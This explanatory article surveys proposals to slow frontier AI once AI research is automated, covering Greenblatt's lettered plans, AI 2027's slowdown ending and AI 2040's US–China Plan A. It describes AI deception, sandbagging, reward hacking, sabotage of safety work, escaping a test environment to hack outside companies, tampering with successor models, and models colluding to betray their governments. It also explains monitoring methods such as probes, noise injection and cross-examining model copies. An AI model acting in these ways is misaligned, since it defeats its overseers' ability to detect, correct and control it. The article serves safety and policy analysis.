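# Proposals for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI when AI research becomes automated

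## What automated AI research is and why slowdowns are timed to it

In a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, rival companies or governments agree to limit how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Several groups have proposed one since 2025, and most would begin it at about the time AI becomes able to do most of the research that produces better AI. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, or AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, from 2030 to 2040. Other proposals would have a shorter delay, leave the pacing to companies, or stop development altogether.

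### How frontier systems improve, and how they go wrong

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers run an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, and the system's behaviour emerges from that process rather than from code written line by line.

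AI systems improve for two reasons. Companies train and run them with more compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing work those chips do. Companies also find better algorithms, training methods and data, which get more capability out of the same chips. This second kind of gain is software progress. Researchers often express both in one unit, "effective compute". If a new algorithm lets a company train a system with one chip instead of four, the company's effective compute has quadrupled.

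Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that more chips and better algorithms were together increasing effective compute about thirteenfold a year. If the stock of chips had stopped growing, he thought, the increase might have been two- or threefold, because the search for better algorithms also depends on chips. He estimated that OpenAI was then using about half of its compute for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers.

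Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and alignment research is the attempt to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a supporting argument, traces the problem to the training process, which leaves no line of code to find and correct when a model misbehaves. In a small case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its own agents broke out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Greenblatt reserves "egregious misalignment" for something worse, in which a system deliberately undermines the tests that people use to understand it.

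### Automated AI research and the intelligence explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing, coding, running and interpreting AI experiments, though people might still choose the goals. Current systems already do part of this work, but estimates of how much vary with who measures it and how.

AI companies have good reasons to automate their own staff's work before anyone else's. They understand the work, they pay some of the highest salaries in the economy for it, and their leaders expect automating it to be worth far more than the wages saved. The work also suits the way models are trained. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, that a company can easily tell which research succeeds because the resulting models perform better. Greenblatt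 suggests that a company might even train models to predict the results of experiments, which would replace some of the intuition it now pays its best scientists for.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. AI systems doing research find a better algorithm, which the company uses to train a better model. That model does more or cleverer research on the same chips and finds the next algorithm sooner. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the AI systems' research capacity grows. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes *k* times as much research work as the one before, because researchers pick the easy ideas first. Suppose also that each doubling multiplies the research work the AI systems can do in a month by *m*. If one doubling takes *T* months, the next takes (*k*/*m*)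 × *T*. With illustrative values of 1.5 for *k* and 2 for *m*, a doubling that takes 4 months is followed by one that takes 3, then one that takes 2¼. If *k* is larger than *m*, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion ends.

Greenblatt, drawing on modelling by the researcher Tom Davidson, thinks progress would probably speed up at first and must slow eventually, because a fixed stock of chips can support only limited progress. He calls these models "very trashy". He also points out that progress could start so fast that it would be alarming even while slowing down.

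His estimate of the starting speed rests on several guesses. He begins with the compute he expected a leading company to have around 2029 or 2030, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human workers. He cuts this to a million if each must match the best human researchers. He estimates that AI workers would be about fifty times as fast as people because they produce text faster, work through the night, hand simple subtasks to quicker models and coordinate better. The same compute could therefore run 20,000 top researchers at fifty times human speed, in a company that might otherwise employ 2,000 to 5,000 people of mixed ability.

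With these figures, Greenblatt's preferred economic model predicts software progress about 50 times as fast as the rate at the time. He thinks that is too high and lowers it to about 20 times, at which a year of progress would take two and a half weeks. He thinks the multiple could be as low as two or three if a shortage of chips for experiments slows the AI researchers.

### Why time might be worth most at that point

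The case for timing a slowdown to automation is partly that changes that would have taken years would arrive in months, while legislatures and safety testers would still work at human speed. Company staff would also lose the ability to follow what their own systems are doing. Greenblatt describes a "rogue deployment", in which misaligned models that write most of a company's code use some of its compute without being monitored and tamper with the training of their successors.

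Kokotajlo adds that developers may not have the fast feedback engineers usually rely on to fix problems. A capable model with the wrong aims has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence than it seems. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design, which they can do only if they have months to spare.

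The same systems could also work on safety. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, with human ability and thinking a hundred times as fast, could solve it in a few years. A month of delay after automation could therefore allow far more safety research than a month before it. Waiting much longer to slow down would be risky, because people can probably still supervise systems near human level, but Greenblatt is sceptical that they could keep control of far more capable ones if those were misaligned.

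As a hypothetical example, suppose that a body of AI capability research would take human staff ten years, and that automation makes all AI research ten times faster. Without an agreement, a company finishes the capability research in one year, and its safety researchers, using the same tools, do ten years' worth of work in that time. If an agreement spreads the capability research over ten years but safety research keeps its new speed, safety researchers do a hundred years' worth of work during the same gain in capability. In a ten-year delay before automation, human researchers would do only ten years' worth of safety work.

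The delay also matters for slower institutions. If a legislature needed two years to pass a law, under the agreement the law would be in force with eight years of the change still to come. Without the agreement, the change would have ended a year before the vote.

The assumptions in this example favor the proposal: safety research gets the full tenfold speed-up, the AI researchers are honest, and the two kinds of research can be separated. In practice, the two kinds of research compete for the same chips.

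### Where people disagree with the argument

Forecasters disagree about when AI research will be fully automated. Kokotajlo's median estimate is the end of 2028. In early 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI would be capable of this within four years and about a 50% chance within eight. If automation came much later than either expects, a slowdown timed to it would matter less today, though preparations might still be worth making.

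The size of the speed-up is harder to settle, and some critics doubt that an explosion will happen at all. The gap between Greenblatt's high figure of 20 and his low figure of two or three comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how much research slows when labour is plentiful but chips are scarce. He knows of no experiment that answers this, but he suggests that a company such as Google might find out by giving some of its research teams a fraction of their usual compute and seeing how much they slow down. At the low end of his range, the argument for timing a slowdown to the automation of AI research is much weaker, though it still has some force because AI already improves quickly compared with how fast governments act.

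People who expect an intelligence explosion still disagree about how dangerous it would be. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn against people under present conditions. Greenblatt put the chance that very capable systems would actively conspire against their developers at about 25% if the developers took no countermeasures, and lower if they did. Both estimates are personal judgements, not based on measurement.

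The premise most in need of support is that automation would speed up safety research as much as everything else. Kokotajlo's own remarks give reason to doubt this. Capability research is easy to automate because anyone can see whether the new model performs better, whereas no test reveals the alignment failures he fears most. A misaligned model could also do poor safety work on purpose. Greenblatt expects that the evidence of this might be only more errors and misleading arguments than anyone had predicted, which a busy company could easily attribute to incompetence. If AI systems turn out to be poor or untrustworthy safety researchers, the delay still gives people time to study them, but the hundred years in the example shrink towards ten.

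Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how much time would be enough. Greenblatt thinks a year of careful delay would have lowered the risk a lot in many of the bad outcomes he can imagine, though not to a level he would call acceptable. Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year and is not certain a decade would be enough.

### Stopping, ramping and holding

People use "slowdown" for arrangements that would affect an AI company in quite different ways. Under a full stop, frontier capability stops rising once the agreement takes effect. For example, under the 2025 draft agreement, states would halt work towards superintelligence until developers could do it safely. Its drafters consider a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment. People could still use existing AI during a full stop, and Kokotajlo reckons that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still change the world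 over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

In a controlled ramp, capability keeps rising under an agreed ceiling, which the parties raise in steps. Plan A follows this pattern for most of its course. Larsen, who co-wrote it, described development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" in Axios' *First look* (2026).

In a hold at a fixed level, the parties let AI capability rise to a chosen point and keep it there while they use the systems. Greenblatt proposes to "pause at human level", close to the point at which AI could run an AI company's research without its staff. Plan A's ramp includes a hold in the mid-2030s, when the parties pause at AI that beats top human experts. They may extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

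The timing argument depends on using AI research labour. A full stop before automation gives up that labour, but nobody has to trust it. A hold at human level makes the labour available, but the systems doing it may already be clever enough to sabotage it. A ramp requires somebody to judge at every step whether the next one is safe.

### The main proposals

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a forecast in story form with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, neither of which they offered as a recommendation. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts that in the slowdown ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down.

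Company-led pacing, a looser idea, gathered support after the July 2026 break-out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. According to the software developer and blogger Willison, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter on 28 July called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for Washington's help with a slowdown plan. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

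| Proposal | Date | Coordinator | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 | The leading US company | Discovery that its best model is misaligned | Months |
| Greenblatt's plans, with a pause at human level | 2025 | Companies or governments, depending on who will act | AI about able to automate an AI company | An extended period |
| Plan A | July 2026 | The US and China, later other countries with major AI programmes or chip suppliers | Approach of automated AI research, around 2028–29 in the scenario | About a decade, with superintelligence in 2040 |
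| Company-led pacing | July 2026 | AI companies, with government support | Automated AI development | Not set |
| Full stop (draft agreement) | November 2025 | States, by international agreement | None tied to automation | Until superintelligence can be developed safely |

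## Shorter slowdowns: AI 2027 and Greenblatt's ladder of plans

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. One company and one government carry out the slowdown without China's agreement, and they start only when the company's best model is already working against the company. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises. They have since recommended a much longer and earlier slowdown, and most of their reasons already appear in the story.

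### The slowdown ending, step by step

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional US company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain uses an older model, Agent-3, to monitor Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes that read a model's internal activity, a little like an EEG, also indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial.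 The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because a pause could let China take the lead.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers tell the committee that the project depends on a model that may be misaligned. Their opponents reply that nobody has proved the model is misaligned and that DeepCent is close behind. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

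OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts. The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The versions can't coordinate a detailed story, so they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading an AI model's internal workings, and had hidden its results so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3.

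The new team builds a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. The researchers avoid training it to make its reasoning look good, since that could teach it to hide its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely unchanged, but people can read its reasoning and would soon notice a plot. The safer design speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, which is slower than in the race but still far faster than normal.

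OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's.

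The extra compute slowly restores the lead. In January 2028, researchers who have been studying Safer-1's readable reasoning find a training method that gives its successor, Safer-2, the goals they intended. By February, Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. Safer-4 follows in April and is superintelligent.

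The last possibility is a deal with China. In December 2027 Chinese leaders want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint AI project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts technical checks to make the other comply. In February the President rejects a compromise and tries to build an overwhelming advantage instead.

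The two countries eventually reach a deal in July 2028, which their AI systems negotiate. DeepCent's newest model is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The model and Safer-4 agree on a public treaty whose enforcement system also enforces their private bargain. Both countries begin to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will uphold the treaty whatever orders it later receives. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while Chinese leaders hear only about the public treaty.

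### A forecast that its authors would not follow

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is a forecast rather than a recommendation. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the branching point and looked for the most likely way people might stay in control. They endorse the committee's decision to slow down but reject many of the choices that follow, and they think the ending is optimistic about how easily researchers could align the models.

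AI 2027's slowdown ending is clearly optimistic. Agent-4 outperforms every human researcher, yet it lies badly enough for people to catch it. Researchers need only about two months to get from Safer-1 to a model with the right goals. By April, AI systems have written most of the safety case for Safer-4 (the argument that it is safe to use), and the human team can no longer keep up with the research. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is so close behind.

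The ending also leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in charge of the most powerful AI in the world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this group could plausibly either hand power back to democratic institutions or keep it for good. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and says it shows that things could in theory turn out well.

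One large advantage of a short national slowdown is that nobody has to persuade a rival. In the AI 2027 scenario, the slowdown begins after a vote by ten people in one country.

### From political will to lead time

OpenBrain has room to slow down only while it is ahead. A project's lead time is the time it can spend on safety before a rival catches up. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sets out five situations with different amounts of lead time. The amount depends on political will, which Greenblatt (2025) defines in a short summary as the willingness of AI companies, the US government and China to act on misalignment. He plans for each situation separately because each calls for different safety work.

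Plan A needs the most political will. Countries would cooperate closely enough to give safety researchers about ten years, invest heavily in their work, and let AI capability rise slowly and under control.

In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. That is enough for a focused safety effort, but researchers would have to choose their problems carefully.

Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. With so little time, it aims for a quick handoff, in which people entrust AI systems with key decisions or further AI development. Greenblatt warns that this handoff might be "janky", or patched together.

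Under Plan D, the company as a whole barely supports the effort to reduce the risk. A small team, perhaps ten people, has limited compute for this work. It tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, so the most useful work is building the political will for one of the other plans.

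OpenBrain's position is close to Plan C. Its two-month lead is at the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The government then helps it, which resembles Plan B, but the help is compute and never gives OpenBrain a lead of a year or more.

### What the odds imply

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and each assumes that the world is already following that plan.

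On these numbers, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points. Moving from Plan E to Plan D would cut it by 30 and would take only a small team with some compute. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving and advancing Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He had argued in his early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that safety researchers think too much about optimistic scenarios, when much of the danger lies in rushed and desperate ones.

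Some invented figures illustrate this reasoning. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of ending up in Plan D, and some technical work could lower the risk there from 45% to 42%. The work would reduce overall risk by 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose a campaign for an international agreement could shift two percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Since Plan A is 38 points safer, the campaign would reduce overall risk by about 0.8 points, roughly half as much as the technical work.

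If the campaign shifted five percentage points instead, it would be worth about 1.9 points, more than the technical work. So someone could accept all of Greenblatt's risk estimates and still put politics first, because the choice depends on how far a campaign can change what governments are willing to do, which those estimates don't measure.

### One safety task on three schedules

Greenblatt has suggested a loop for building a reliable test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Researchers deliberately produce a scheming model that the existing tests fail to catch, study it to improve the tests, and then try to produce a scheming model that can beat the improved tests. They could begin with weak models and carry the methods over to stronger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one round takes three months.

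In ten years, researchers could complete forty rounds. They could track how well the tests worked across several generations of models and ask rival laboratories to try to defeat the tests. If the tests kept failing on one type of model, developers could drop that design and train another.

Two years would allow eight rounds. Researchers might get from weak models to one near the frontier, but they would probably have to settle on a design early. If they discovered in the sixth round that their approach didn't work, they would have six months left to find another.

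Six months would allow two rounds. The company would have to start with the models it was already using, and might then hand over its research to a stronger model that nobody had put through the test. It might do better to copy OpenBrain, give up on detecting hidden schemes, and accept a slower model whose reasoning people can read. A Plan D team could run the same two rounds with less compute, but it would have little power to hold back the next model if the test failed.

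Automated research would shorten the rounds, perhaps to days. But the early rounds would probably catch the crudest problems, so forty rounds wouldn't necessarily be twenty times as valuable as two. Extra rounds also don't address a basic weakness of the method, which is that a model researchers have taught to scheme may behave differently from one that learned to scheme by accident.

### The same letters in *AI 2040*

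*AI 2040* also has Plans A, B, C and D, but its B and D differ from Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's letters describe how much political will there is, whereas those in *AI 2040* stand for courses of action. As thezvi summarises the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, candidates propose bold plans for AI, and the government adopts one in 2029.

| Letter | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
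|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation gives about ten years for safety work | The US and China agree to slow down for about a decade |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | The US sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | The leader spends its lead on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
| D | A small team works on safety with little support from its company | Companies race to superintelligence |
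| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Not used |
| S | Not used | Governments shut down frontier AI development |

Plans A and C are similar in both sets. Plan B is easier to confuse because Greenblatt defines it by who gains the time and how much, whereas *AI 2040* defines it by sabotage. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* are a small example of the *AI 2040* version.

Plan D is the hardest plan to match between Greenblatt and *AI 2040*. Greenblatt's Plan D is a strategy for people trying to reduce risk inside a company that won't slow down. In *AI 2040*, Plan D is the race itself, which thezvi considers mostly the path the world is still on. Greenblatt's 45% can't simply be applied to that race, because a race in which nobody does serious safety work would be closer to his Plan E.

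### Why the authors now want an early, international deal

The move to Plan A is partly a move from forecasting to recommending. *AI 2027* said that the eventual policy proposals would be quite different. thezvi recalls critics complaining that *AI 2027* offered no practical way forward.

The main reason for making the slowdown international is that a country acting alone can slow down only for as long as its lead over a rival lasts. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead almost at once, and every later request for more time meets the same objection about DeepCent. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls a joint system of AI regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the writing to Plan A, explains that in the new scenario the US government realises it has no control over events while the race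 continues. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". He and his colleagues want several companies in several countries to develop AI slowly and safely, instead of one dominant project.

An early start matters because people can still make the decisions. In AI 2027, Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work by the time the company slows down. When the United States and China sign a treaty, their leaders are relying on AI advisers, and China's AI is lying to the Chinese leaders. If governments agreed before automation was complete, people could write the terms themselves and check them with systems they still understood. They would also have several chances to notice a mistake before anyone built a superintelligence.

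An early deal needs the consent of governments that don't yet feel threatened, and *AI 2027* gives some reason to doubt that they would agree. In the story, the United States is more reluctant than China. Chinese diplomats approach the United States about arms control in the summer of 2027, while it is comfortably ahead, but without success. American officials consider a treaty but would rather extend their lead.

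Kokotajlo, whom thezvi quotes, accepts that governments may ignore Plan A but thinks it is still worth recommending what would actually be good. Greenblatt, who worked on *AI 2040*, doubts that Plan A will happen, which fits his earlier advice to concentrate on Plans C and D. But he thinks a partial or clumsy version would keep much of the benefit, provided that countries could verify what the others were doing and AI research was very open. A weak agreement could then grow into a stronger one, whereas a company that has used up its lead has no more room to slow down.

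## Plan A: a US–China deal lasting about a decade

*AI 2040* follows the slowdown year by year, from the present until superintelligence arrives in 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. More than a dozen supplements cover topics such as verification, economics and alignment in detail.

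Kokotajlo summarises the plan in four principles. First, governments gain time by banning the rapid intelligence explosions that automated AI research could cause, so that progress continues at what 80,000 Hours calls "a more historic pace". Second, companies publish their AI research. Third, advanced AI spreads to many companies and countries, which Kokotajlo expects to happen by itself once nobody can race ahead in secret. Fourth, progress stays reversible. If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more compute than the old one had.

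### A recommendation with forecasts inside it

Plan A is advice to the United States, written as a story. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that the authors had American leaders make only good choices, while everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would, which includes trying to thwart America when they have something to gain. The story is therefore a conditional forecast of what would follow if the United States took the authors' advice.

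Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised his July interview. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo has revised his own estimate at least once since publication. Even if Plan A happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Overall, he thinks people will not solve alignment in time.

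The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Alexander remembers Kokotajlo describing it as a floor, a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it would eventually lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

### From a halt to a handoff

After the 2028 election, an American president offers China a joint system of regulation. Each government declares where its AI chips are and moves them into licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country can enter. Both also stop all new training runs, but the data centres still run finished models, so people can keep using existing AI systems. The governments put this first version together in a hurry, and Alexander estimates that the equipment to monitor training properly would take one to two years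 to prepare. Meanwhile, the two governments negotiate at length over the rules for resuming training.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a shared ceiling on capability. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build and sell the models, but they do so in monitored data centres. The United States and China raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the results. The plan calls for capability to rise fairly fast at this stage because safety research on weak models teaches less. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) proposes continuing until AI is about as capable as it can be while people can still control it.

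By 2032 AI is transforming industry as well as research, and the countries agree to limit AI-run industry too. Under the terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, they confine it to special economic zones and let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equivalent to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

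In the story, the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost every task. The authors think people could contain such systems inside secure data centres even if some were misaligned, but they don't think that would work for a superintelligence. They forecast that, by default, AI would go from expert level to superintelligence in only two months. In the story, the hold extends this to about five years. Alexander describes the plan as using expert-level AI for about ten years, roughly twice as long as in the story.

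Lie detectors for AI become reliable in 2037. By 2038 alignment is a science with standard procedures, and engineers can write an AI's goals directly into the model instead of relying on training to produce them.

The handoff comes in 2040. Alexander says people give AI systems the "sovereignty layer" of government, while presidents and party leaders keep control of day-to-day policy. For example, if somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, an aligned AI would refuse. The intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story. He would give the trusted AI systems until 2100 if they judged that they needed that long to be sure of building a safe superintelligence.

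Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before making a deal with China, and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so he expects American limits to slow them down too.

### Who would decide what

| Who | Role in Plan A |
|---|---|
| National regulators | Ban the most dangerous research practices and supervise the companies in their own country |
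| The Consortium (the states in the deal) | Agrees the shared ceiling, the hold, the caps on robots and compute, and any bans that apply everywhere |
| AI companies | Choose how to train and align their models within those limits |
| Outside risk assessors | Judge whether new methods and models are safe, and advise regulators |
| Foreign inspectors | Check data centres and chip factories in the other country |

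Under Plan A, each country has authority over its own companies and can see what companies in the other countries are doing. There is no world regulator, so if American officials object to something a Chinese company does, they have to persuade the Chinese government to make the company stop.

Kokotajlo expects the deal to resemble the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty. The two countries were almost enemies before the war, and the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project during it. Even so, their staffs were in constant contact about supplies and who would invade where. In Plan A, hundreds of officials from each government would talk to each other all the time.

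Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A resembles the worst kind of central planning, with "a cadre of elites" deciding which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators would set only low minimum standards, and companies would compete to solve alignment in their own ways. Where the countries limit quantities, as with robots, they would issue a fixed number of permits and let companies trade them.

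The authors also argue that governments already have most of the power that Krier fears. An American president can use the Defense Production Act to take control of a company's work, or use export controls to block a model's release, and the public may never see the evidence, whereas under Plan A everyone could. One reader objected that such moves now use up a good deal of a president's political capital and might fail in court, so having these powers in law doesn't mean a president can use them routinely. In the same discussion, one of the authors accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and wrote that anyone who expects governments to handle this badly should count it as a drawback.

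It is less clear how much say smaller countries would have. In Alexander's account, the United States and China bring other countries in as observers who don't quite vote. They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. But in the story, democracies in general seem to have real influence over the Consortium, and China would have reason to resist any arrangement that let them outvote it.

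### Total research transparency

The system works only if governments know what companies are doing, so Plan A relies on total research transparency. Companies would publish their training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could see roughly what an AI company's own researchers can see, and run roughly the same experiments.

Some information would stay secret. Companies would secure the weights of frontier models (the numbers that training produces) so tightly that even their own researchers couldn't copy them. Conversations with customers would remain private, and most of the training data would be kept in a closed database that only AI systems could audit in full.

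One of the four reasons given for so much openness is that it would make regulation better. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, describes the current difficulty in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had spent months preparing a report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before asking the companies a question, it had to show how the answer would bear on misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when a wider group saw the material, they raised many new points.

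Public training code would also make regulators' rules easier to enforce. Several AI companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning, a precaution that OpenBrain also takes in *AI 2027*, but some have reported doing so by accident. If the code were public, researchers at rival companies, who know the subject best and have a strong incentive to look, could spot such a mistake and point it out immediately.

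A second reason is that openness would spread power more widely. Smaller companies could copy published algorithms and catch up with the leaders. Citizens could check which values a company had trained into its models. If a company wanted to make an AI used by the army secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, it would have to hide that from everyone who reads its code.

Making all the research public would also let the countries do without a single global regulator. Such a regulator would need the power to inspect and overrule companies everywhere, which neither the US nor China is likely to grant. Instead, each government could supervise its own companies while the others monitor the work and raise objections.

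The fourth reason is that companies would have less to gain from racing. Suppose a new training method costs $1 billion to develop. It might earn a company $3 billion if rivals took a year to work it out, but only $500 million if they could copy it the next day. Total transparency would therefore make the method unprofitable, and the company wouldn't develop it. In the proposal, this loss of incentive is an advantage, because nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm. But companies would also have less incentive to develop better safety methods, so governments might have to pay for some of that work or require it.

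A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed almost the opposite policy, in which governments would let only people with security clearance see advanced research and would punish leaks. The commenter believes AI has advanced mainly because researchers shared their ideas openly, as Google did when it published the design behind today's language models. One of the authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, but was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared.

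The two sides are worried about different stages of research. Transparency gives companies less reason to look for new algorithms, but it spreads the ones they find, including to covert projects. It slows AI down only if the weaker incentive matters more than the faster spread. That seems plausible for methods that cost a billion dollars to test, but less so for ideas that are cheap to test and that an academic might publish anyway.

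Other critics think Plan A would make the wrong things public. Plan A favors publishing code over weights, partly because nobody can yet interpret weights well and partly because open weights are easier to abuse. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from published code. One reader replied that the most common fault in today's AI agents is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. AI companies can inspect all their training data and still fail to eliminate reward hacking. The reader would prefer published weights because researchers have more tools for studying them.

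This may be the hardest part of the plan politically. Companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give away much of its lead over China. The METR staff member would love total transparency but expects governments to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors. One author has said that Plan A could work with less openness. But Greenblatt regards very strong transparency and verification as the core of the plan, which suggests that governments couldn't weaken transparency very far.

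### Why ten years and not two or fifty

A two-year deal would be too short. If monitoring equipment takes one or two years to prepare, the deal might end at about the time inspectors could first check a training run. The research would also take longer than two years, because Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop and start again several times.

He also expects developers to face safety taxes, meaning the extra resources or lost performance that come with using a safer method. For example, a safer training method may use more compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to train for longer. Several such delays could easily add up to more than a year. Finally, Kokotajlo argues that people almost never solve deep problems in three months.

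Alexander lists several reasons not to wait fifty years. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before lapsing, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the AI deal collapsed before anybody had used the time well, the race would resume with the same problems unsolved.

A second danger is cheating. The authors estimate that governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A third danger is that training takes fewer machines as chips and algorithms improve. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, a few hidden machines could evade any inspection system.

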